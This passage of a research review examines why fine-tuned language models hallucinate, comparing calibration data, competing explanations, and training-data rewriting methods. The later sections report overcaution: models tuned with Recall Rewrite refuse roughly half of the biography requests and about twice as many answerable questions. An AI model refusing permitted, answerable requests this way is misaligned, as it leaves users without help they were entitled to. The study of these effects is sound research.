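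| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at 40% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues, however, want the model to be told the penalty, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer when errors are serious.

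In one experiment, four leading models of early 2026 answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if they judged their two answers to be inconsistent. This safeguard reduced wrong answers in every model, but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

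When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. The comparison at a penalty of zero is not like for like, because the team replaced the safeguard with a step that picked the better of two answers. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the rule therefore did not stop the models from guessing too often.

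This experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not show that they caused the models' habits. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Showing a causal effect would require training the same model under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the proposal is limited in practice because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

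### Calibration before and after post-training

If pre-training favours probabilities that match how often the model is right, and later training favours guessing, calibration should get worse after pre-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers.

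Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the same thing in six newer models, using MMLU. They sorted the answer options into ten bands by the probability the model gave them, and compared the average probability in each band with the share of options that were correct. If the options in a band have an average probability of about 95% but only 75% are correct, that band has an error of 20 points. The calibration error is the average of the band errors, weighted by the number of options in each band.

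They also tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, to check whether the format was responsible.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned with template | Calibration error, base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
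| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated than its base model. Most of the increase in calibration error appeared without the chat template, so the template is a minor cause. Calibration worsened less in the larger model of each family than in the smaller one.

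Released chat models have usually also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback both lead to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline to evaluation, arguing that developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

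Models can be much more overconfident when they have to produce the answer themselves. *BAS* (2026) reports that five models typically had calibration errors of 60 to 90 points on SimpleQA. Adjusting the confidence scores to match the models' accuracy on a separate set of questions reduced the errors to a few points.

Tuning may preserve the information that makes the base model better calibrated. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers found a direction in base models' internal activity that tracks confidence, and used it to raise or lower the confidence that the tuned versions stated. They suggest that tuned models may still have this signal but fail to express it faithfully. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can teach a model to respond to signs of unfamiliarity by either refusing or guessing.

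These measurements do not test the theorem directly, because "calibration" means different things in the two cases. In the theorem, a model is calibrated if its output matches the training text. A model that declined every question it was unsure of would be badly calibrated in that sense, because the text usually gives an answer, but it would make fewer false statements. The models in the table are badly calibrated because they are too sure of their answers, which does not reduce false statements. So Kalai and Vempala can say that post-training traded calibration for fewer hallucinations in GPT-4, while others see the same loss of calibration as a sign of harm.

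### What the account leaves unexplained

The pre-training text determines the share of facts seen once, so that part of the bound is the same for every tuned version of one base model. Only the miscalibration term, δ, can differ between versions. Yet Gekhman and colleagues got different accuracies from one base model by changing only the facts in the tuning answers, and Kang and colleagues turned guesses into refusals by changing only the answers to unfamiliar questions. Gaps in the base model therefore can't explain the differences. Each team also used the same scoring rules for all the models it compared.

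Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tuning data matter, citing Gekhman's experiment as evidence that fine-tuning on new information can first reduce hallucinations and later increase them. When Miao and Kearns fine-tuned language models on biographies and repeated as little as 5% of the examples, false statements fell by up to 40%, although the share of facts seen once stayed the same. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Miao and Kearns interpret this as useful miscalibration, since repetition concentrates the model's probability on facts it has learned well. The theorem allows for this through δ, but it does not predict which tuning sets will have this effect.

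The loss of known facts is harder still for the incentives account to explain. A model that reliably names Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind can't score higher by changing its answer, whatever the penalty for errors. Forgetting a correct answer lowers the accuracy score. When Gekhman and colleagues chose the stopping point with the highest accuracy, they avoided most of the damage.

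The theory also fits long answers poorly. It counts a biography with one false claim as an error, just like one with twenty. Kalai and colleagues mention that degrees of hallucination would be more natural here, but they don't work them out. The theory therefore can't predict how factual precision changes when a model learns to write more fully, which Wu and colleagues measured.

### Common ground with the behaviour account

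The incentives account and the behaviour account largely agree about invented answers. Gao argued that a model imitating better-informed people must make up the facts that they know and it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues make much the same point with a statistical theorem, which applies to any error-free set of examples, including question-and-answer dialogues. A model that says "I don't know" where the examples always give an answer no longer matches them.

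In both accounts, too, training can change a model's willingness to answer without adding to its knowledge. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training makes hallucination worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Schulman similarly worried that annotators' answers can teach a model to guess.

If the behaviour account is right, developers can remove one cause of invented answers by matching the tuning answers to the facts the base model learned in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues doubt that better training methods will be enough as long as leaderboards mainly reward accuracy, because a model that declines to answer when it is unsure will rank below one that guesses. They would therefore change the main benchmarks first.

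## Which explanation the experiments favour

The four accounts predict different results when a developer tunes a model on unfamiliar facts. Some entries in the table come from the accounts' proponents. Ghosal and colleagues prove that suppressed facts remain among their small model's stored associations, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* points out that a habit of guessing should do the same harm whatever the new names look like. The other entries are inferences from how each account works.

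| Account | Which questions the model gets wrong | Spread to unrelated topics | Does the form of new names matter? | Can the model recover the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Those it never knew | Yes, wherever it lacks knowledge | No | It never had most of them; any known fact it misses should still be there |
| Suppression | Those about weakly stored facts | Mainly through shared wording | Little | Yes, the fact is only hidden |
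| Interference | Those about known subjects that resemble the new ones, weakly stored facts first | Only where internal representations overlap | Yes, realistic names do more harm than codes | Perhaps in part |
| Incentives | Those about facts that pre-training missed or barely covered | Yes, but the errors exist before tuning | No | No, but different scoring would encourage it to decline |

Suppression and interference should both do the most harm to weakly stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where accuracy fell by 18 or 19 points on MaybeKnown questions and by 11 or 12 on HighlyKnown ones. This result is therefore not evidence for one account over the other. Changing the names or the wording of the questions is a better test.

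### What the invented-place test can settle

In Kaplan's test, the model forgot far more about real places after learning invented places with realistic names than after learning random codes. This counts against the idea that a habit of guessing caused the forgetting, unless the model trained on codes learned to guess only about things that look like codes.

The base model does distinguish realistic names from codes. Kaplan and colleagues trained a probe on its internal activity to recognise cities, and on average the probe gave real cities a 91% probability of being cities, realistic invented names 71% and codes 29%. But the training data also contained facts the model had already learned, which rewarded it for using them. As the model learned 10,000 realistic names, the similarity between its representations of pairs of real places also changed by about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.02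 under self-distillation, which prevented most of the forgetting. Interference would produce such a change, whereas a habit of guessing gives no particular reason to expect it.

However, the test counts only places that the model knew before tuning, so it can't assess the behaviour account of invented answers. In the same training run, a model might forget where Milan is because of interference and also become more likely to name a country for a village it has never seen. The test would count only the mistake about Milan. The best evidence on invented answers is still Kang's experiment on changing the training answers.

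The test also covers only one small model and one kind of question, always worded the same way apart from the place name. Because only the name varied, the result is evidence against the suppression account, which Kaplan and colleagues did not set out to test. A model that ignored the name would give the same country for every place. Theirs eventually gave the right country for every invented place, so it must have been using the names by then, yet it had still forgotten many real places. Suppression could have caused some of the forgetting earlier in training, or a partial loss of attention to the names could have hidden the most weakly stored facts, but neither looks like the main cause.

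### Which part of the network does the damage

In Ghosal's proof, the harm comes from changes in the matrix that controls attention. But Kaplan's model forgot just as much when that matrix stayed frozen and only the feed-forward layers changed.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers. When they trained only the output matrices, the model learned 9% of the new facts and still correctly answered 92% of the held-back known questions. When they trained only the input matrices, it learned 24% and answered 88%. When they trained the whole layers, it learned 94% of the new facts but answered only 78% of the known questions. The model lost more old facts as it learned more new ones, as one would expect from interference. The relationship is not exact, because training a single type of attention matrix sometimes lowered accuracy on the known questions to 90% although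 the model learned almost nothing new.

Attention patterns may still have shifted even when only the feed-forward layers changed. To find out, researchers would have to measure attention to the name in a model with frozen attention parameters. Dang and colleagues' success in penalising changes to the attention layers' outputs shows that the damage passes through those layers at some point. It doesn't show that the damage begins there, because the outputs also depend on the feed-forward layers.

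### Similar names and similar questions

Dang's experiment varied the wording and kept the resemblance between names constant, so that resemblance can't explain why accuracy fell more on close rewordings than on paraphrases. Kaplan's varied the names and kept the wording constant, so shared wording can't explain why realistic names did more harm than codes.

Both results make sense if the damage depends on how similar whole questions are. By the time a transformer produces an answer, its internal representation combines the name with the words around it, so two questions can overlap through similar names or similar wording. The associative-memory model in Kaplan's paper gives each subject a single key. If the key stood for the subject and the question together, the same mathematics would predict more damage from both kinds of similarity.

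Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that such a change is necessary. They put question-and-answer text into continued pre-training instead of fine-tuning. When they updated the model after every example and the birth years in the text belonged to unknown people, the model recalled only 1.9% of the known birth years in the test, compared with 41.9% when the text covered known people. Its recall of death years for the same test group barely differed between the two cases (46.3% and 47.7%). If only the resemblance between names mattered, recall of both kinds of fact should have fallen. However, the known death years in the text probably helped preserve recall of death years, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the question.

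The damage also depended on the number of updates. With 16 examples per update, which meant far fewer updates, recall of birth years fell only from 65.5% to 56.0%.

In Gekhman's 2024 experiment, the loss of accuracy spread from questions such as where a place is located to questions such as who founded a company. This result is harder to interpret. A general habit of guessing could explain it, but so could suppression or interference, because all the questions were short and similar in form. The overlap accounts have a slight advantage because they predict smaller losses on the new kinds of question, as the experiment found.

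### Are the lost facts still there?

If tuning erases facts, the developer has to teach them again. If it only makes them harder to recall, a change of prompt or a little more training may be enough.

Experiments on fine-tuned models give evidence for both explanations. Palit's models recovered some old facts without training on them again, and Dang's method of ending training with a few known facts improved recall even of other types of fact, so fine-tuning can't have erased everything the models got wrong. But recall of birth years fell to 1.9% even on a generous test, in which Dang and colleagues tried five prompts, each with five solved examples, and gave credit if any prompt produced the right answer. After that much training, a reminder of the question format did not bring the facts back, though a few rounds of training on known facts might still have done so.

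Three larger studies deal with the same problem in finished models, which have already gone through instruction tuning and often further training.

### Answers a model can rank but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model holds information about an answer that it doesn't produce. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and they added the correct one by hand if it was missing. Another language model marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They then measured knowledge of a question *q* as

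$$K(q)=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that the team trained on the model's internal activity to recognise correct answers. If the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output, the model has what the team calls hidden knowledge.

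One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. Using the probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and using the probe ranked all eight correctly. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

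The probe did better than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than the best output score's (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition that also required the model to give the answer a probability below 1%.

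Some of this knowledge is useful in practice. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but a real system cannot ensure that.

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it measures what someone can read from the model's activity, which may be more than the model can use. Ranking the right answer first is also easier when the model produces few distinct wrong answers. More importantly, the team had no base models for comparison. Gekhman and colleagues raise the question of whether fine-tuning fully erases the facts it makes a model get wrong, but their experiment does not test this.

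### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately in larger models, using only the models' answers. They asked each question eight times, and a model passed if more than half of its clear answers were right. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed with either of two prompts containing the original passage, and as known if it passed all four plain questions. For example, two of the plain questions asked where Oasis played their first gig, and the other two named the Boardwalk club and asked for the band.

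The strongest of the 13 models tested had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Recall failures caused more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Increasing model size mainly improved storage. The share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

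Whether a model recalls a fact it has stored can depend on how the question is posed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions were asked in the original direction and 74% when they were asked backwards. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options to choose from, backward questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models. The models could evidently recognise the answer to a backward question even when they couldn't produce it.

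Rewording a question without reversing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. If suppression tied to particular words caused much of the recall problem in commercial models, rewording should sometimes have recovered a missed answer. Developers tune these models on far more varied text than Dang and colleagues used, which may prevent that kind of damage or spread it across all wordings.

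These results also weaken the part of the incentives account that attributes errors to facts missing from the model altogether. Such gaps explain few of the strongest models' errors, at least on facts from Wikipedia. The part about guessing is less affected, because a model that can't recall a stored fact still has to guess or decline.

### What reasoning recovers

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that this helps even with simple facts, such as a birthplace, where there is nothing to work out. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that were not stored. For Gemini-3-Pro, it improved recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. The models also became more consistent from one attempt to the next, so they weren't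 just producing a wider variety of guesses.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the stored knowledge is the same either way. They asked each model 2,000 factual questions and measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

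Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. The team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, the benefit on SimpleQA-Verified shrank.

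The content of the reasoning matters too, apparently because recalling one fact makes related ones easier to recall. With reasoning off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The team then switched reasoning off again and gave the model the list without the statement that revealed the answer, and it still answered correctly. Across both question sets, lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

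This also means a false memory can lead to a false answer. The team used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain of reasoning.

| Facts in the reasoning | Correct final answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct final answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Harder questions may produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still did worse, but this evidence is weaker. It comes from a regression line with a slope below 1, and random noise would also flatten the line when groups have as few as ten attempts. When the team kept only attempts that recalled facts and got them all right, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

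Models may not make full use of this ability. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. They concluded that such models don't, by default, reason about stored facts as well as they can.

These studies make it likely that many wrong answers about thinly covered facts are failures of recall. They do not show that instruction tuning caused the failures, because none of them tests the same facts in both a base model and its tuned version. Recovering a fact through reasoning does not favour one explanation either, since suppression, mild interference or a tendency to guess too soon could each have hidden it. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may impair access to a fact without erasing it.

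### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The best evidence for each account comes from a different setup. Kang's experiments mainly concern guesses about unfamiliar questions, while Kaplan's concern only facts the model knew. The missing experiment would test all the interventions in one setup and score questions the model never knew separately from those it once knew.

Researchers could start with one base model and use SliCK to pick out questions it always answers correctly and questions it never does. They would then tune many copies, changing one thing at a time:

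- whether the unfamiliar subjects in the training data have realistic names or codes
- whether the training answers to unfamiliar questions are correct or "I don't know"
- whether training is ordinary, uses self-distillation, penalises changes in attention or freezes some layers
- whether training ends with a few known facts.

Every copy would answer both groups of questions, and the researchers would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

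If interference causes the forgetting and imitation causes the guessing, self-distillation should protect the known answers and leave guesses about never-known questions largely unchanged. Using codes instead of realistic names should do the same, unless the model learns to guess only about codes. If suppression causes the forgetting, attention to names should fall before accuracy does, and training on a few known facts at the end should restore most of the lost answers, even after the model has memorised all the new facts. Training on "I don't know" would be less informative by itself, because it removes both the reward for guessing and the new facts that could interfere.

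The researchers could then let each copy reason about the questions it no longer answered correctly, and apply a probe like the one in *Inside-Out*. If neither method recovered an answer that the base model gave, tuning had probably erased the fact.

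## Whether changing the training data adds accuracy or only caution

Nobody has yet run that combined experiment, but several teams have tried to fix the problem by fitting the training answers to what the base model learned in pre-training. Nearly all of them report higher factual precision. Precision can rise because the model recalls more, but also because it leaves out low-confidence details or refuses to answer. Omissions and refusals spare users some false statements without giving them more true ones.

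### Four ways to rewrite the answers

Becker and colleagues compared four methods on one base model, Qwen 3 4B. They took the opening exchanges of 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection, and used the same training settings throughout. The methods differ in how they produce the training answers:

- FLAME, by Sheng-Chieh Lin and others, replaces the human answer with one that the base model writes after seeing a few similar examples. It keeps the human answer if the request needs no factual knowledge, as with summarising a text.
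- UNITcut, Wu's method, removes the claims with the highest CCP uncertainty from the human answer.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does, and asks the model to expand it. GPT-4o-mini then checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and removes every claim that fails the team's recall test.

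Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 of the 39,853 claims that depend on knowledge, but the median rewritten answer kept 97% of its characters. For example, one answer to the woodchuck tongue-twister originally said that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day, so a woodchuck would chuck a pound of wood. The base model couldn't recall the figure, so the rewritten answer says "a modest amount of wood" instead.

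The rewriting model can replace an answer with a refusal if too little of it remains, and it did so in 302 cases. One request was to name the song a quoted lyric came from, which was "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model attributed the lyric to U2 in all ten attempts, so the training answer became a statement that the model had insufficient information.

### What the models wrote about 500 people

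The table gives the results for writing 500 biographies, a task that differs from most of the training data. The numbers of false claims are calculated from the published precision and the number of supported claims.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Precision | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
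| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME did not help. It trains a model on text the base model generated, which includes false claims as well as the facts learned in pre-training that FLAME assumes it contains. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that FLAME did slightly worse on biographies than ordinary tuning. Both comparisons tested only FLAME's fine-tuning step, without the preference training that the full method includes.

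UNITcut scored much lower than Recall Rewrite, but it went beyond ordinary caution by making the model better at choosing what to leave out. The model made about a third fewer false claims while stating almost as many true ones, and it refused no more often. On WildHalu, its precision rose from 76.6% to 81.2%, and it stated slightly more true claims than the model tuned on the original answers.

Recall Rewrite has the highest precision, but the model tuned with it refused to describe half of the people and stated half as many true claims. Becker and colleagues also tested a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, comparing only Recall Rewrite and ordinary tuning. Recall Rewrite raised precision from 37.3% to 47.3%, but it also raised refusals from 3 to 120 and reduced supported claims from 5,347 to 3,730.

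### How much of the gain comes from refusing

Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore by 42 points, but this version of the score counts a refusal as a fully supported answer. Becker and colleagues compared the two Qwen models person by person, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain came from refusals.

Both models refused to describe the same four people. Both described 248 of the other 496, and only the ordinary model described the rest. The figures below are approximate because they come from published averages.

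| People | Ordinary tuning, true claims | Ordinary tuning, false claims | Recall Rewrite, true claims | Recall Rewrite, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 described by both models | 3,650 | 3,870 | 2,550 | 1,980 |
| 248 described only by the ordinary model | 1,420 | 5,130 | 0 | 0 |

Recall Rewrite refused to describe 248 of the 500 people, and only about 22% of the ordinary model's claims about those people were true. Replacing a score of about 22 with 100 for each refusal raises the average by 248 × 78/500, or about 39 points, so roughly 39 of the 42 points come from refusals.

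Precision excludes refusals, but it still depends on which people the model describes. It rose by 20 points overall. Among the 248 people that both models described, it rose from 48.5% to 56.3%. So about 8 of the 20 points come from better answers about the same people, and the other 12 come from skipping the hard cases.

Even the 8 points may partly reflect shorter answers. For these people, Recall Rewrite's biographies contained about 18 claims, compared with about 30 in the ordinary model's. They had half as many false claims and 30% fewer true ones. But precision usually falls towards the end of a long answer, so a model that simply stopped sooner would also lose more false claims than true ones.

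The refusals were mostly sensible. For 224 of the 248 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. That model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only one refusal was about someone it described mostly correctly, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On WildHalu, however, 8 of the 55 refusals were about subjects that the ordinary model described well, including the blood thinner Lovenox, for which all 21 of the model's claims were true.

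In some cases, the new training data also seem to have brought out a correct answer. The ordinary model described Monocle3 as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while Recall Rewrite's model correctly described it as software for analysing gene activity in single cells. But Recall Rewrite's model did worse on Glaceon, a Pokémon, inventing a pair of wings for it and making 15 false claims, compared with the ordinary model's 4. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these differences are probably luck.

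### Changing only the share of known claims

The four methods change several things at once, so the team also ran a more controlled test. Every training set paired the same 1,777 requests with informative answers and the same 302 with refusals. The sets differed only in the share of knowledge-dependent claims in each answer that were known.

| Known share | Claims per training answer | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Precision |
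|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse often. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly placed "I don't know" answers suggests that a model learns to refuse unfamiliar questions only if familiarity predicts which training answers are refusals. Familiarity does predict this in the fully known set, because the model can recall the facts in the other answers, while the refusals tend to go with less familiar questions. When half of the facts in the other answers are unknown, familiarity predicts refusals much less well.

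This may also be why the half-known model was barely better than the one with none known. Both described nearly everyone, including the most obscure people, while the fully known model skipped 214 people and was 12 points more precise than the half-known model. Recall Rewrite gained about as much precision by skipping people in the main comparison, so most of the difference here could come from which people the models described.

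Another reason is that a half-known training set is already an extreme case. In the original data, 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims were known, so the 50% set had more than twice the original share of unknown claims. If most of the harm occurs before that point, adding more unknown claims would change little. The test included no training sets between 50% and 100% known, the range that matters most to developers.

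The half-known model was also better than its precision implies. It made about 22 claims per biography, compared with 19 for the model trained on unknown claims, and 16% more true claims. The shorter training answers in the 0% set probably raised the latter model's precision by making it write less. Becker and colleagues acknowledge not controlling answer length.

They interpret the test as confirming that a larger share of known claims improves factuality. The test does show that the facts in the training answers affect the model's behaviour when the number of refusals is fixed, but the largest change was in how often the model answered.

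Another test gave a similar result. The team applied Recall Rewrite's usual filter but kept only 100 refusals in the training data. The model then refused to describe 66 people instead of 252, and its precision was 43.9% instead of 56.2%. UNITcut's precision was slightly higher, at 45.1%, and its model stated far more true claims (5,043 compared with 2,989). A stricter filter, which removed a claim if even one of the base model's answers contradicted it, reached 49.3% precision with only 40 refusals. But that model had become cautious by saying less, making about 12 claims per biography compared with 28 after ordinary tuning.

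### Refusing questions the model could answer

UnknownBench shows more directly how often caution leads a model to refuse answerable questions. Half of its questions are answerable and half are not, so the published precision and recall of a model's refusals are enough to calculate the share of each kind it refused.

| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused, ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
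|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Made-up concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Ordinary question with a made-up noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

False refusals roughly doubled in all three tests. Overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake, rose by 3 or 4 points on the made-up concepts and nouns and fell by 2 points on false premises. So the model mostly became more willing to refuse both kinds of question, and improved only a little at telling them apart.

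Some of these false refusals probably come from faults in the training data. Of the 302 training refusals, 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, including 7 that had lost none. One of those 7 answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today could have eaten pizza. The tuned model also refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, mostly creative tasks such as writing a joke about a tax official. It did as well as the ordinary model on the requests it answered.

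GPT-5-mini made these decisions while rewriting the answers, so the data can be matched to the model's knowledge without them. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when no claim has been removed, but that would fix only the 7 clearest cases. A better rule would have to cover many of the 114.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Developers can also keep the unfamiliar questions and change the answers. In a training set that was half Known and half Unknown, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question, so the table gives both models' results as a share of all the questions.

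| Training answers for Unknown questions | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling reduced correct answers by about 7 points and wrong answers by about 35, which most users would consider worthwhile. It may still have protected some knowledge during long training. The share of correct answers fell by 2 points between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch, compared with 4 points when the model was trained on the original answers. That would make sense if memorising new facts causes forgetting, because the relabelled set contains no new facts.

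Wu and colleagues' second method, UNITref, was meant to avoid any loss of detail. It leaves each training answer unchanged and adds a section called a reflection, which lists the claims with high CCP uncertainty. If there are none, the reflection is a statement of confidence in the answer, and if there are more than ten, it is a general warning. The model learns from these examples to add a reflection to its own answers.

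The truthfulness and informativeness of the answers did not change significantly, so the method's value depends on how useful the flags are. Wu and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims the model flags and the share of true claims it leaves unflagged. Flagging at random scores 50%, and UNITref scored between 50% and 55% in the main experiments. A model that flagged 35% of its false claims and 25% of its true ones would score 55%, and its flags would not help a reader much.

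The model had learned to flag the claims that CCP rates as uncertain, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%, but CCP uncertainty predicts falsehood poorly. Even when the team calculated CCP for every claim in the output and chose the best threshold afterwards, balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 65%. Such a method misses errors the model is confident about and wrongly flags correct guesses.

### Keeping the amount of detail constant

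*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* includes a control that the original UNITcut experiment lacked. When training the chat models on their own writing, the team kept a fixed number of claims from each text, chosen either by the probe or at random.

Before this training, Mistral-7B made about 63 claims per biography, with a precision of 29.6%. Training on randomly chosen claims cut that to 12 or 13 claims and raised precision to 53.4%. Training on claims that passed the probe raised precision to 76.6%, at a similar length and refusal rate. So about half of the total gain came from selecting claims with the probe, and the rest came without selecting for truth or familiarity. Precision was higher with the probe than with random selection in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 9 to 28 points.

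*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also reports that claims accepted only by the probe were usually shorter than those accepted only by a check against Wikipedia. Some of the improvement may therefore come from vaguer statements, since "She was a scientist" counts as one true claim, the same as a sentence that gives her field and university.

NOVA filters whole training examples instead of single claims. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the base model answer each instruction several times. They counted an example as familiar if the model's internal representations of its answers were similar and many of the answers meant the same as the training answer. They ranked the examples by familiarity and quality combined and kept the top 5%.

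Training Llama 3 8B on the Alpaca examples that NOVA selected, rather than on the full dataset, raised biography precision from 42.4% to 50.3%, with no refusals and slightly more facts per biography. Three filters that ignore familiarity reached about 48% with the same number of examples, perhaps because a much smaller dataset also contains far fewer unfamiliar facts. On a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, precision was 41.9% with the full dataset, 43.7% with examples selected on quality alone, and 50.5% with NOVA, so dataset size doesn't explain the whole gain. Selecting on familiarity alone gave 55.6%, but the model's score for following instructions dropped from 64.6 to 48.6.

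### Teaching the facts before the task

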